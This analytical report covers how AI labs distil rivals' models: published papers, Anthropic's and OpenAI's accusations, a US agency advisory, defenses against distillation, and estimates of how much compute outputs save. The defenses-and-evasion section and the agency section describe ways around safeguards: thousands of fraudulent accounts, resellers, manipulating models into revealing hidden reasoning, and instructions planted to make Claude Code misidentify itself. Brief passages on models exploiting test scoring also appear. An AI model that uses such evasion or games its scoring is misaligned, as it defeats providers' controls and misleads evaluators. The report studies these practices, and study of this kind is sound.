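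In the main experiments of *The Distillation Game*, a student taught by an open model with 7 billion weights scored 57 percent on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH, about as well as students taught by GPT, Claude and Gemini. This also suggests that, for small students, a leader's model is no better a teacher than a free one. Larger students have trouble too. natolambert reports that the main open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that an unexpected, smaller model often works best.

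However, training on a leader's outputs does not in itself rule out overtaking it. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher scored 20.5 percent on GSM8K and a student of the same design scored 14.4 percent before distillation. After distillation, the student beat the teacher.

### Why leaders show summaries

The GSM8K result shows why a company might want to hide its models' reasoning. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, it gave other reasons besides competition. It wanted to read the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users, which works only if the reasoning has not been trained to look acceptable. OpenAI did not want to show customers reasoning that had not been trained this way.

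Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning, then replaced it with summaries. A Google product manager called the change "purely cosmetic" and said very few people read the reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Developers who used the reasoning to find errors objected. Fear of distillation was the likely reason for the change, according to Interconnects.

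Anthropic says distillation is one reason it withholds Claude's raw reasoning. Its developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that no setting returns this reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, though the newest models return one only on request. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. They receive it in encrypted form and send it back with their next message so that Claude can continue from it. Claude may also refuse a request to set out its reasoning in its answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds a safety argument, that a student model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

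Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned less from summaries of reasoning than from the full reasoning, but generally more than from answers alone. natolambert puts more weight on the hidden reasoning, writing that the data would be very hard to train on without it, so labs look for ways to extract it. Both may be right, because a short summary can contain every step of a grade-school problem but leaves out most of the steps in an hour of programming.

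### Defenses and evasion

A company can also alter the text it sells so that customers can use it but students learn less from it. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, using the 7-billion-weight open teacher. Antidistillation sampling, which other researchers proposed in 2025, runs a small stand-in student alongside the teacher and steers the teacher away from words that would teach the stand-in most. The team's own method, Product-of-Experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities:

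released probability ∝ teacher^(1−γ) × stand-in^γ.

Suppose the teacher gives one of two possible words a probability of 90 percent, and the stand-in gives it 20 percent. With γ = 0.65, the released model gives that word about 47 percent. The probabilities change little where the teacher and the stand-in agree.

The team then trained two student models on each version of the text, one on all the examples equally and the other mainly on the most useful ones.

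| Test and defense | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to write the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

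Both defenses looked strong against the ordinary student but much weaker against the selective one, which made no extra requests to the teacher. A real follower could also choose its prompts and query the teacher again, so it would probably recover more. On GSM8K, defending the model would lower the seller's own accuracy by about five points and a careful imitator's by five to eight. The seller would also need more compute for every customer.

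Customers would notice some of these defenses. Antidistillation sampling sometimes produced traces that broke down into one repeated word. A third defense, from another team, rewrote each trace after the teacher had finished and cut a student's GSM8K score from 58 to 9 percent. Allouah and colleagues found that the rewriting had reduced the median trace from 240 words to two, so the defense worked by removing nearly all the reasoning, much as hiding it would.

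Leading labs' terms forbid using their outputs to train competing models, and the labs try to catch people who collect outputs for this purpose. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for patterns typical of distillation, and it bans accounts. On its newest models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning can use it. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced stricter rules for handling that reasoning, starting with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse. Other researchers are working on hidden statistical marks that would let a company detect whether another model was trained on its model's text. Such marks might help in court but would not undo the training.

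Collectors respond by spreading their requests over many accounts, sometimes thousands. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from summaries and answers, which can give a student model a substitute for the hidden text without breaking the encryption.

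## How widely do followers train on leaders' outputs?

Most of the main Chinese followers have probably trained on the outputs of American models, and at least one American follower has too. There is strong evidence that this happens, but almost all the information on how much comes from the leaders themselves, and outsiders cannot check it.

### What Chinese developers publish

The best evidence comes from people who describe the practice in their own papers, since they have no reason to invent it. For a story AsiaOne carried in November 2026, Reuters reporters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies were writing software to automate it and employing specialists to prepare the training material.

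| Researchers | Teacher | What they took from it | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, November 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | about 5,000 answers, turned into examples in two languages | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | training text in languages other than Chinese | smaller Qwen models |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan, February 2026 | GPT-4o | plans for dividing programming problems among several agents | a smaller model that organizes such work |

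A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on leaders' outputs appeals to labs short of compute because a lab can pay an American company once for an expensive answer to a difficult question, then use it in as many training runs as it likes.

These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at a leading follower, train models on the outputs of American ones. They are much weaker evidence about the followers' best models. Alibaba's paper concerns smaller versions of Qwen, and the Meituan project relied on GPT-4o almost two years after its release, when much stronger models were on sale. Companies rarely publish where the training data for their flagship models came from, so a search of published documents would miss the cases that matter most. The figure of 300 is the number of documents the reporters read, not the number of models they found. Some of the documents are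 government guidance, such as a January 2026 policy from eight agencies on AI in manufacturing, which encourages distillation but does not tell anyone to use an American model as the teacher.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives its main figures.

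| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the operators were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for use in RL, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

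DeepSeek, the company most people associate with distillation, accounts for less than 1 percent of the February total. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day across 25,000 accounts, or about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer might send that many, so spreading the exchanges across many accounts helps them pass for ordinary use.

In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, added up these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Its headline total is at least 44.8 million exchanges, but its figures for the four companies sum to 45.35 million. The difference seems to be due to rounding, because Anthropic's February figures for three labs sum to 16.55 million, while SCSP's headline uses Anthropic's rounded "over 16 million". SCSP warns that all of these are allegations by the provider that nobody has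 independently verified.

Anthropic says it matched accounts to labs using internet addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting Claude's outputs, and saw it redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models on release day, so this last detail is weaker evidence than it may seem.

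Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available, but it published only a summary and kept the logs. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it advocates export controls on chips and cites the distillation campaigns as a reason to keep those controls.

Even if every attribution is right, the totals could overstate the amount of distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs go through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Chinese programmers also use Claude to write software, which breaks Anthropic's regional rules but is not distillation. Anthropic says it can tell the difference because distillers send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. But it doesn't define an exchange. An agent may send dozens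 of requests while working on a single task, so 13 million exchanges about coding could amount to far fewer than 13 million training examples.

The totals could also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects. Martindale points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that a follower can also buy records of other people's conversations with an American model. The follower then needs no account, and the leader sees only its ordinary customers.

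### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's main disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), describes operators who had been trying since early July to extract the reasoning that the company's models keep from customers. They manipulated their conversations with the models so that the reasoning came out, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

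*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked a core part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI is more careful about what the operators did with the material, calling the activity "consistent with" distillation. A leader can see what a customer asks for, but usually has to infer that the customer trained a model on the answers. Most press coverage leaves out this distinction. For example, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the accusation as one of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's models.

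Google has disclosed much less. In February 2026 it described an attempt involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reports. That is fewer than Anthropic counted even from DeepSeek. Followers may train on Gemini's outputs less, or Google may have caught this attempt early, or it may have chosen to publish only one case.

### Official accusations and Chinese replies

The American government took up the companies' complaints in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign organizations, mostly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. The campaigns let these organizations release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The planned response was mild. It included sharing information with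 American AI companies and helping them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Lawfare doubted that this would deter any Chinese lab.

In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where there had been theft, but made no concrete commitments.

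The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and a smaller lab, StepFun, had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. ByteDance is the only main Chinese follower they did not name.

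The agencies say some of the companies get access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. Others buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If one route closes, their software automatically switches to another. MiniMax planted instructions meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

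The advisory also lists the American models that each company used, but the lists contain obvious mistakes. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, which could explain some of the eight, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the stated period ended. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot would not have needed to deceive anyone to learn from it. The list also includes the disputed claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

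These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists closely, so the lists add little to what the companies had already said. The errors do not show that the campaigns never happened, and the agencies may have classified evidence. The agencies' boldest conclusion is that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the scale of the data collection does not show how much the finished models depend on it.

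The Chinese government replied the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also called the accusations groundless, but said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

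The second reply defends distillation in general but does not address whether Chinese labs trained on American models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately answer the Associated Press in September, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about Anthropic's letter in June. Their silence is poor evidence either way, because a lab that admitted training on the leaders' models would also be admitting that it broke their terms.

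### Western labs do it too

Distilling a rival's model was common in American universities before anyone accused DeepSeek of it. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples for less than $500 and used them to fine-tune the smallest version of Meta's Llama. They called the result Alpaca and barred commercial use of it, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to build competing models.

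Among companies, the clearest case is Elon Musk's xAI. InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026) ("Elon Musk's xAI suspected of using Claude data from Anthropic") relays press reports that xAI spent months training its coding models on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January 2026, but according to the same reports, xAI's engineers carried on through personal accounts and intermediaries, much as the Chinese labs did. These reports are second-hand. However, Musk has also acknowledged in court that xAI partly used OpenAI's technology to train its Grok models, and called this industry practice. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, describes the hours of evidence Musk gave in late April in his lawsuit against OpenAI. His admission is better evidence than a leader's count, because he had nothing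 obvious to gain from it.

Whether American leaders train on rivals' outputs depends partly on which labs count as leaders. xAI was a follower for most of its history, but its Grok 4 matched the best model available in July 2025. So a lab can train on its rivals' outputs and still reach the frontier, at least for a while. The American agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. If they are right, xAI has both distilled other labs' models and had its own distilled.

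There is much less evidence that the three current leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train on rivals' outputs. In 2023 The Information reported that a Google researcher had resigned after warning that the company was training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's answers. Google denied doing so. Anthropic says that frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but this doesn't involve rivals' outputs. Graylin's statement that American labs distill one another is therefore true of some labs, but nobody has published anything about the three leaders comparable to Musk's admission. Leaders also have less reason to train on rivals' outputs, because they have less to learn from them and more to lose if caught.

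### Method, breach of contract or theft

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and the American agencies and the Chinese Commerce Ministry broadly agree. They disagree about whether it becomes an "attack" when a company does it to a rival without permission. Anthropic uses that word freely, while OpenAI prefers "adversarial distillation". The Chinese ministry calls the term "attack" a smear on an industry-wide practice and a double standard. SCSP draws the line at authorization, and is concerned about companies using deception or bypassing access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities. By that test, distilling through a false account is objectionable even though the training method is legitimate. The Chinese complaint of a double standard has some force, since xAI reportedly used similar routes and the September advisory covers only Chinese companies.

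Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters noted in November 2026. It can still breach the leaders' terms, although OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. A leader can sue a customer who breaks these terms or close their account. But a lab that buys through a reseller may have no contract with the leader.

Theft is harder to establish. American copyright law protects only what humans create, and OpenAI's terms already give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive. A trade secret claim has better prospects. Federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, which seems to cover opening thousands of accounts under false names. But it also expressly allows reverse engineering, and a follower could argue that learning from a product's answers is reverse engineering. Compulife v. Newman (2020) favors the leaders, because a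 federal appeals court held that a company could be liable for using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's website, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free.

The American government has so far relied on other tools. The bill that a House committee passed in April would punish distillation campaigns directly. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, a label Alibaba is challenging. The Commerce Department, however, held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. On 12 June it also restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, because officials feared that military intelligence services in China and elsewhere would use them. Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide for a time. This stopped distillation of those models more completely than any ban on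 accounts could, although the order was not about distillation, and it also cut off every paying customer.

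## How much of a follower model's ability comes from leaders' outputs?

Training on a leader's outputs probably lets a follower reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. That would not close the roughly tenfold gap in compute between the richest labs and many followers. The estimate is rough because nobody has published an experiment that measures the effect directly. The fact that many followers train on leaders' outputs is weak evidence that it matters much, since, as Mowshowitz says of Moonshot, a lab would distil Claude even if it helped only a little.

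The value of the outputs also depends on what the lab would otherwise have done. Suppose half of a model's post-training examples came from Claude, but the lab could have produced equally good ones in a month. The outputs then saved the lab a month, whatever share of the training data they made up.

### What DeepSeek-R1 passed on to smaller models

The best public measurements come from a follower, DeepSeek, whose own model supplied the outputs. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's answers, including four built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared the models' scores and sizes. For R1's size, it counted only the active weights, the 37 billion out of 671 billion that R1 uses on any one token.

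| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but only about a third of it on AIME. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The smallest student scored nine points above that, compared with 46 points for R1. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and the smallest student here had already lost most of them at 25 times smaller than R1.

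Size is therefore a serious limit for small models but matters much less for a follower's flagship model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Mowshowitz puts at the upper end of the possible sizes for Claude Opus.

Epoch classes the R1 student models as distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. A lab that buys answers from a leader gets only text. If DeepSeek needed only text too, its results are better evidence of what such a lab could achieve, provided the lab also gets the leader's full reasoning.

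### How much compute this could save

Epoch AI also expressed the gains as pre-training compute. To reach a given score, a distilled model needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. These results differ too much for either to represent general ability. They probably differ because MATH scores depend on careful working, which a student model learns quickly, while GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, which comes mostly from pre-training.

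For a broader measure, Epoch looked at two other cases. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Based on Arena's March 2026 ratings, users would have preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one at about the same rate. Such votes are a lenient test, and the mini models fall further behind on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

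Epoch weakly guesses from this that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. The formula used earlier for the lag, ln *k* / ln *g*, roughly converts that saving into time, assuming that ability depends only on effective compute and, here, that every lab's compute quadruples each year.

| Saving from leaders' outputs | Remaining gap, if the leader has 10 times the compute | Implied lag |
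|---|---|---|
| none | 10× | 20 months |
| 1.5× | 6.7× | 16 months |
| 3× | 3.3× | 10 months |
| 5× | 2× | 6 months |

A fivefold saving would explain the whole gap between the lag predicted from compute and the lag testers observe. A threefold saving would leave about four months of that gap, which would have to come from published methods, hired staff and the followers' own research.

The lower rows probably overstate the saving from leaders' outputs. Epoch's evidence concerns the cost of producing one finished model, but AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, and outputs replace only some of those. If outputs replaced a third of all the compute a lab uses, the lab could do 1.5 times as much with the same compute. Leaders also distil their own models, including unreleased ones, so they get part of the saving too. Still, Epoch considers distillation the most convincing of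 the explanations it examined for how labs with little compute keep up.

### Four billion tokens and a hundred billion

DeepSeek's smaller models learned from about 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch estimates that what MiniMax allegedly took from Claude came to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many. It rounds the number of exchanges down to 10 million and assumes 10,000 tokens in each.

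Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave a range of 10,000 to 25,000, and the figure of 10,000 is its low end. The table applies that range to each of Anthropic's allegations, including two from September 2026. That month, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of more than 23 million further exchanges between May and July, and DeepSeek of 12.1 million in 14 days of July, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) ("Secretly passing user requests to Claude?").

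| Alleged campaign | Implied tokens | Compared with the R1 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February | 1.5–4 billion | 0.4–0.9 times |
| Moonshot, reported February | 34–85 billion | 9–21 times |
| MiniMax, reported February | 130–325 billion | 33–81 times |
| Alibaba, April–June | 288–720 billion | 72–180 times |
| Moonshot, May–July | 230–575 billion | 58–144 times |
| DeepSeek, July | 121–303 billion | 30–76 times |

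If the allegations are right, almost every campaign collected enough output to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Lambert notes that the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped build, had 20 billion tokens and that ten times as many would have been reasonable. He and Epoch both think the amounts reported in February could make such an improvement.

A token from Claude is less useful for training than a token from R1. R1's outputs included its complete reasoning, but Claude's customers normally do not see Claude's. In agent work, much of an exchange is also files and command results sent by the customer's own software, not text Claude wrote. Lambert adds that training on some teachers' outputs unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

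The quantity of leaders' outputs a lab collects is, on its own, a poor guide to how much they help its model. DeepSeek's February total was close to the amount used to train the R1 students, yet Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4. He thought a small team was probably running an experiment that most of DeepSeek did not know about.

### The case that reinforcement learning does most of the work

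Lambert makes his fullest argument in a later post, as natolambert, replying to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had claimed that distillation now happens during RL and matters more than before. Lambert says distillation happens earlier, in the fine-tuning that first gives a model the habit of reasoning. After training its model on a leader's answers, a lab generates more examples, filters them, and finishes with a great deal of RL. As labs have scaled up RL, it has come to contribute more of the final performance relative to fine-tuning.

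He expects outputs to help most when a lab enters a field where it has no training pipeline of its own. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect a leader's solutions to some physics problems, use them for a first round of training and go on from there.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, reaches a similar conclusion. He calls a leader's outputs "cold-start" data, which give a model enough skill to begin RL. In RL with checkable answers, the model learns from its own attempts, and text from another model is bad for this. But a model that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from, so outside examples help it start.

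If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^100, or 1 percent, so RL has almost nothing to reward. If training on a leader's answers raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance becomes 63 percent. Without those answers, the lab would need 10,000 attempts per problem for the same chance. The advantage of training on the leader's answers disappears as the model improves, because a model that succeeds half the time already produces plenty of successes for RL to reward.

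Millidge says a lab with no outside examples can let its model make many attempts and fine-tune it on the ones that work, though this takes more compute. In his experience, getting the first successes is rarely the main obstacle. Labs struggle more with building varied practice environments, stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and checking answers reliably, and a leader's outputs solve none of these problems.

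Both writers know the work first-hand, and both work with models trained partly on other models' outputs, so they have reasons to think the practice legitimate. Their argument is strongest for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It is weaker for office work or advice, where a leader's model may be the best judge available. It also leaves open how much more computing a lab would need without a leader's outputs. A lab that could replace them only by using more of its scarce chips still depends on them for part of its speed.

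In his February article, Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for labs that cannot buy enough chips. But he does not think it is a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training, or that its effect would be clearly visible in how far they lag behind the leaders.

### What the outputs replace

Millidge compares distillation with how Western labs get their data. Western labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve tasks and write out their reasoning. Chinese labs distill the models that learned from those experts. Distillation is faster and much cheaper, but China has plenty of experts who could do the same work.

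Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's despite the similar name, is less sure that they could do it now. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese labs and found no developed industry selling such data. One team had tried Chinese vendors and given up because their data was poor. The author expects an industry to appear quickly if labs need one, since it requires little capital or technology, and concludes that losing access to leaders' outputs would be a temporary setback.

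The same article argues that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are short of data, while labs inside large companies can use data from their companies' other businesses. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba does not fit this explanation, since Alibaba is one of China's largest internet companies and allegedly ran the largest distillation campaign. Either Alibaba's own data were the wrong kind for training agents, or it found Claude's answers cheaper.

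### The official view

American officials give distillation a much larger role. One told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also says that distillation significantly shortens development and cuts the cost of training a frontier model. Lambert and Millidge could accept both effects, but they disagree with the officials about how large they are.

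The timing does not support the officials' case. By Epoch's scores, the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed until January 2025 and widened again over the rest of that year. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap grew during it. Chinese labs may have distilled earlier models too, and the gap might have widened more without the campaigns. But a claim that distillation was the main cause needs evidence for both possibilities, and the agencies have published none.

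### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most contested case. On 22 July 2026, about a week after its release, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist of American intellectual property. China rejected the charge and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

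Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to the accusation in a post noting that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusation political and reckless.

Xian's first date is wrong, or at least incomplete. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, as Nolan (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic switched the model off after the government restricted it on 12 June. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. K3 appeared on 15 or 16 July, depending on the source, so the public could use Fable for roughly three days in June and two weeks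 in July before K3 came out.

This rules out Fable as a source for K3's pre-training, which must have started well before June, but not for late fine-tuning. If Moonshot collected its alleged 23 million exchanges at an even pace, it gathered about 250,000 a day. At that rate, it could have collected 800,000 examples, the number used to train the R1 students, in a little over three days. Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens is also a tiny job compared with pre-training on trillions.

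Turning such examples into a better model takes longer, because filtering, further data generation and RL come afterwards. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. Mowshowitz thinks the distillation came largely from Fable. The timing fits Lambert's account better, since older Claude models had been on sale for months and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. So the White House may be right that Moonshot distilled Claude but wrong about which model it used.

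#### K3 calls itself Claude

In one user's count, K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict the next token in Claude's text also learns the phrases Claude often uses, including its name. He adds that training without Claude's raw reasoning would probably not have this effect. If so, K3's claim is a sign that Moonshot obtained some of that reasoning.

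Anthropic's September report suggests another explanation, that a Kimi customer who asked the model its name may have been talking to Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 Kimi customers' requests to Claude in ten days, mostly to Opus models, and returned Claude's answers as its own. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* ("Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it"), reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that Anthropic did not know whether customers had been told. The user who kept count did so before Moonshot published K3's weights, so the answers had to come from a hosted service. Anyone can settle the question for K3 itself by running the downloaded weights and asking the model its name.

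The same allegation casts some doubt on K3's early scores because, as 林 notes, testers need to know which model produced the answers. But the allegation cannot explain all of the scores, since K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published, and passing requests to Opus would not produce scores above Opus's own.

#### K3 writes and reasons like Claude

Users quoted by Mowshowitz found several resemblances between K3 and Claude. In a statistical comparison of many models' text, K3's was suspiciously close to Claude's. Like Claude's, K3's reasoning ends with decisions about formatting. The researcher Jan Betley reported that both models give a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question concerns investing in Anthropic.

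Such a specific quirk is hard to explain without Claude's text somewhere in the training data. But it is poor evidence about ability, because the 2023 study of imitation models found that style transfers more easily than skill. Comparisons of style can also mislead about the source. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of favorite words that suggested DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but also suggestions that Anthropic's models had learned from DeepSeek's. As AI text spreads across the web, a model can pick up another model's habits without its developers querying that model.

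#### K3 is weak where Claude refuses

K3 was unexpectedly poor at cyberattacks for a model so good at coding. One user guessed that the leaders' safeguards may make cyber tasks hard to distil, but thought it more likely that open models were just further behind in reasoning. Mowshowitz found the distillation idea interesting, since a model trained largely on Fable's outputs would learn little about tasks that Fable refuses. If the idea is right, a follower's abilities should have gaps wherever its teacher's safeguards are strict. But Moonshot may simply have left cyber tasks out of K3's training.

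#### How much of K3 this could explain

K3's abilities also owe a good deal to its size. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged its pre-training to be about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which would put it roughly eight months behind. Mowshowitz's median estimate for the whole model was six months behind. These rough figures suggest that post-training, including both distillation and Moonshot's own work, closed about two months of the gap. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has no obvious interest in praising K3, did not think distillation could explain away its performance.

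The only numerical breakdown is Gavin Leech's guess, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Source of K3's outsized benchmark gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, which generalizes poorly | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting the tests' scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that leaders did not already have | 10% |
| Real gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

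The 15 percent is a share of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, not of everything the model can do. K3 was exactly on the trend for Chinese models in the preliminary Epoch index, so by that measure it had no unusual gain to attribute. Leech attributes 3 of the 15 points to imitating Claude's text and 12 to using leaders' models as judges, either to choose among K3's own answers or to grade data that Moonshot generated. If he is right, the usual account, in which a follower model copies a leader's answers, misses most of the benefit. Style comparisons miss it too, because using a model as a judge has little effect on how the follower model writes.

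### The missing experiment

To measure the effect, a lab would start with two copies of one pre-trained model. It would fine-tune the first on a leader's outputs and the second on its own examples, then give both the same RL. Both copies would need the same total compute, including the compute used to produce the second copy's examples. The lab would record the final scores and how long each copy took to reach a given score, since a leader's outputs may save time without raising the final score. It would have to repeat the experiment with different amounts of RL to test Lambert's claim that the benefit fades.

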